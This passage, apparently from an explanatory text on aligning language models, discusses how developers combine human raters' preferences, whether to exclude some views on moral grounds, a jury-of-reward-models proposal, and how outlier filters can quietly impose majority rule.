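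**Exclusion on moral grounds** would leave out some sincere views. Developers already train models not to write racist text or help with crimes, and few people would want a proportional share of answers to do so. The argument for exclusion is that an equal say doesn't entitle anyone to an answer that degrades or endangers other people. The objection is about who decides which views to exclude and how long that decision lasts. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had built a widely used AI system with the values of their time. People today would find that system repressive, and it would have held back moral change.

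Freedman wants developers to combine preferences with an explicit rule that others can inspect and dispute. In her system, a separate reward model for each rater ranks several candidate answers, and a jury of these models votes. The developer adds new raters as values change. In tests with simulated raters from different centuries, changing either the jury's membership or the voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

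A developer can combine parts of these positions, for instance by ruling out certain answers and dividing the rest in proportion to raters' preferences. Ruling out an answer discards less than removing the rater who prefers it, because someone who prefers a racist joke may still be a good judge of which explanation of photosynthesis is clearer.

### Whether an outlier filter makes this choice

Removing the 20 minority raters gives the same contested gap as using the median, so the filter in effect imposes majority rule without protected limits. The strict 75% cutoff in the InstructGPT calculation would cut the minority's share of the pool from 20% to about 1%. A developer who calls this quality control may never have to defend that split, as they would if they announced it as a policy.

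The charge applies to some filters more than others. Removing people who paste copied text doesn't favor either side on contested pairs, unless one group does it more often. Even an agreement filter differs somewhat from majority rule, because it also discards the minority's votes on shared pairs, which none of the four positions would justify.

Ordinary pooling also makes an unstated choice, since it applies the Borda count even if the developer doesn't know about it. Some developers do explain their filters, as HelpSteer2 does for its 2-point limit.

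A developer can identify a filter's purpose by asking whether they would still remove the same raters if all of them proved sincere. If so, the reason is moral or political, and the developer should publish it. Otherwise, the developer needs evidence beyond disagreement with the majority that these raters are careless or dishonest.
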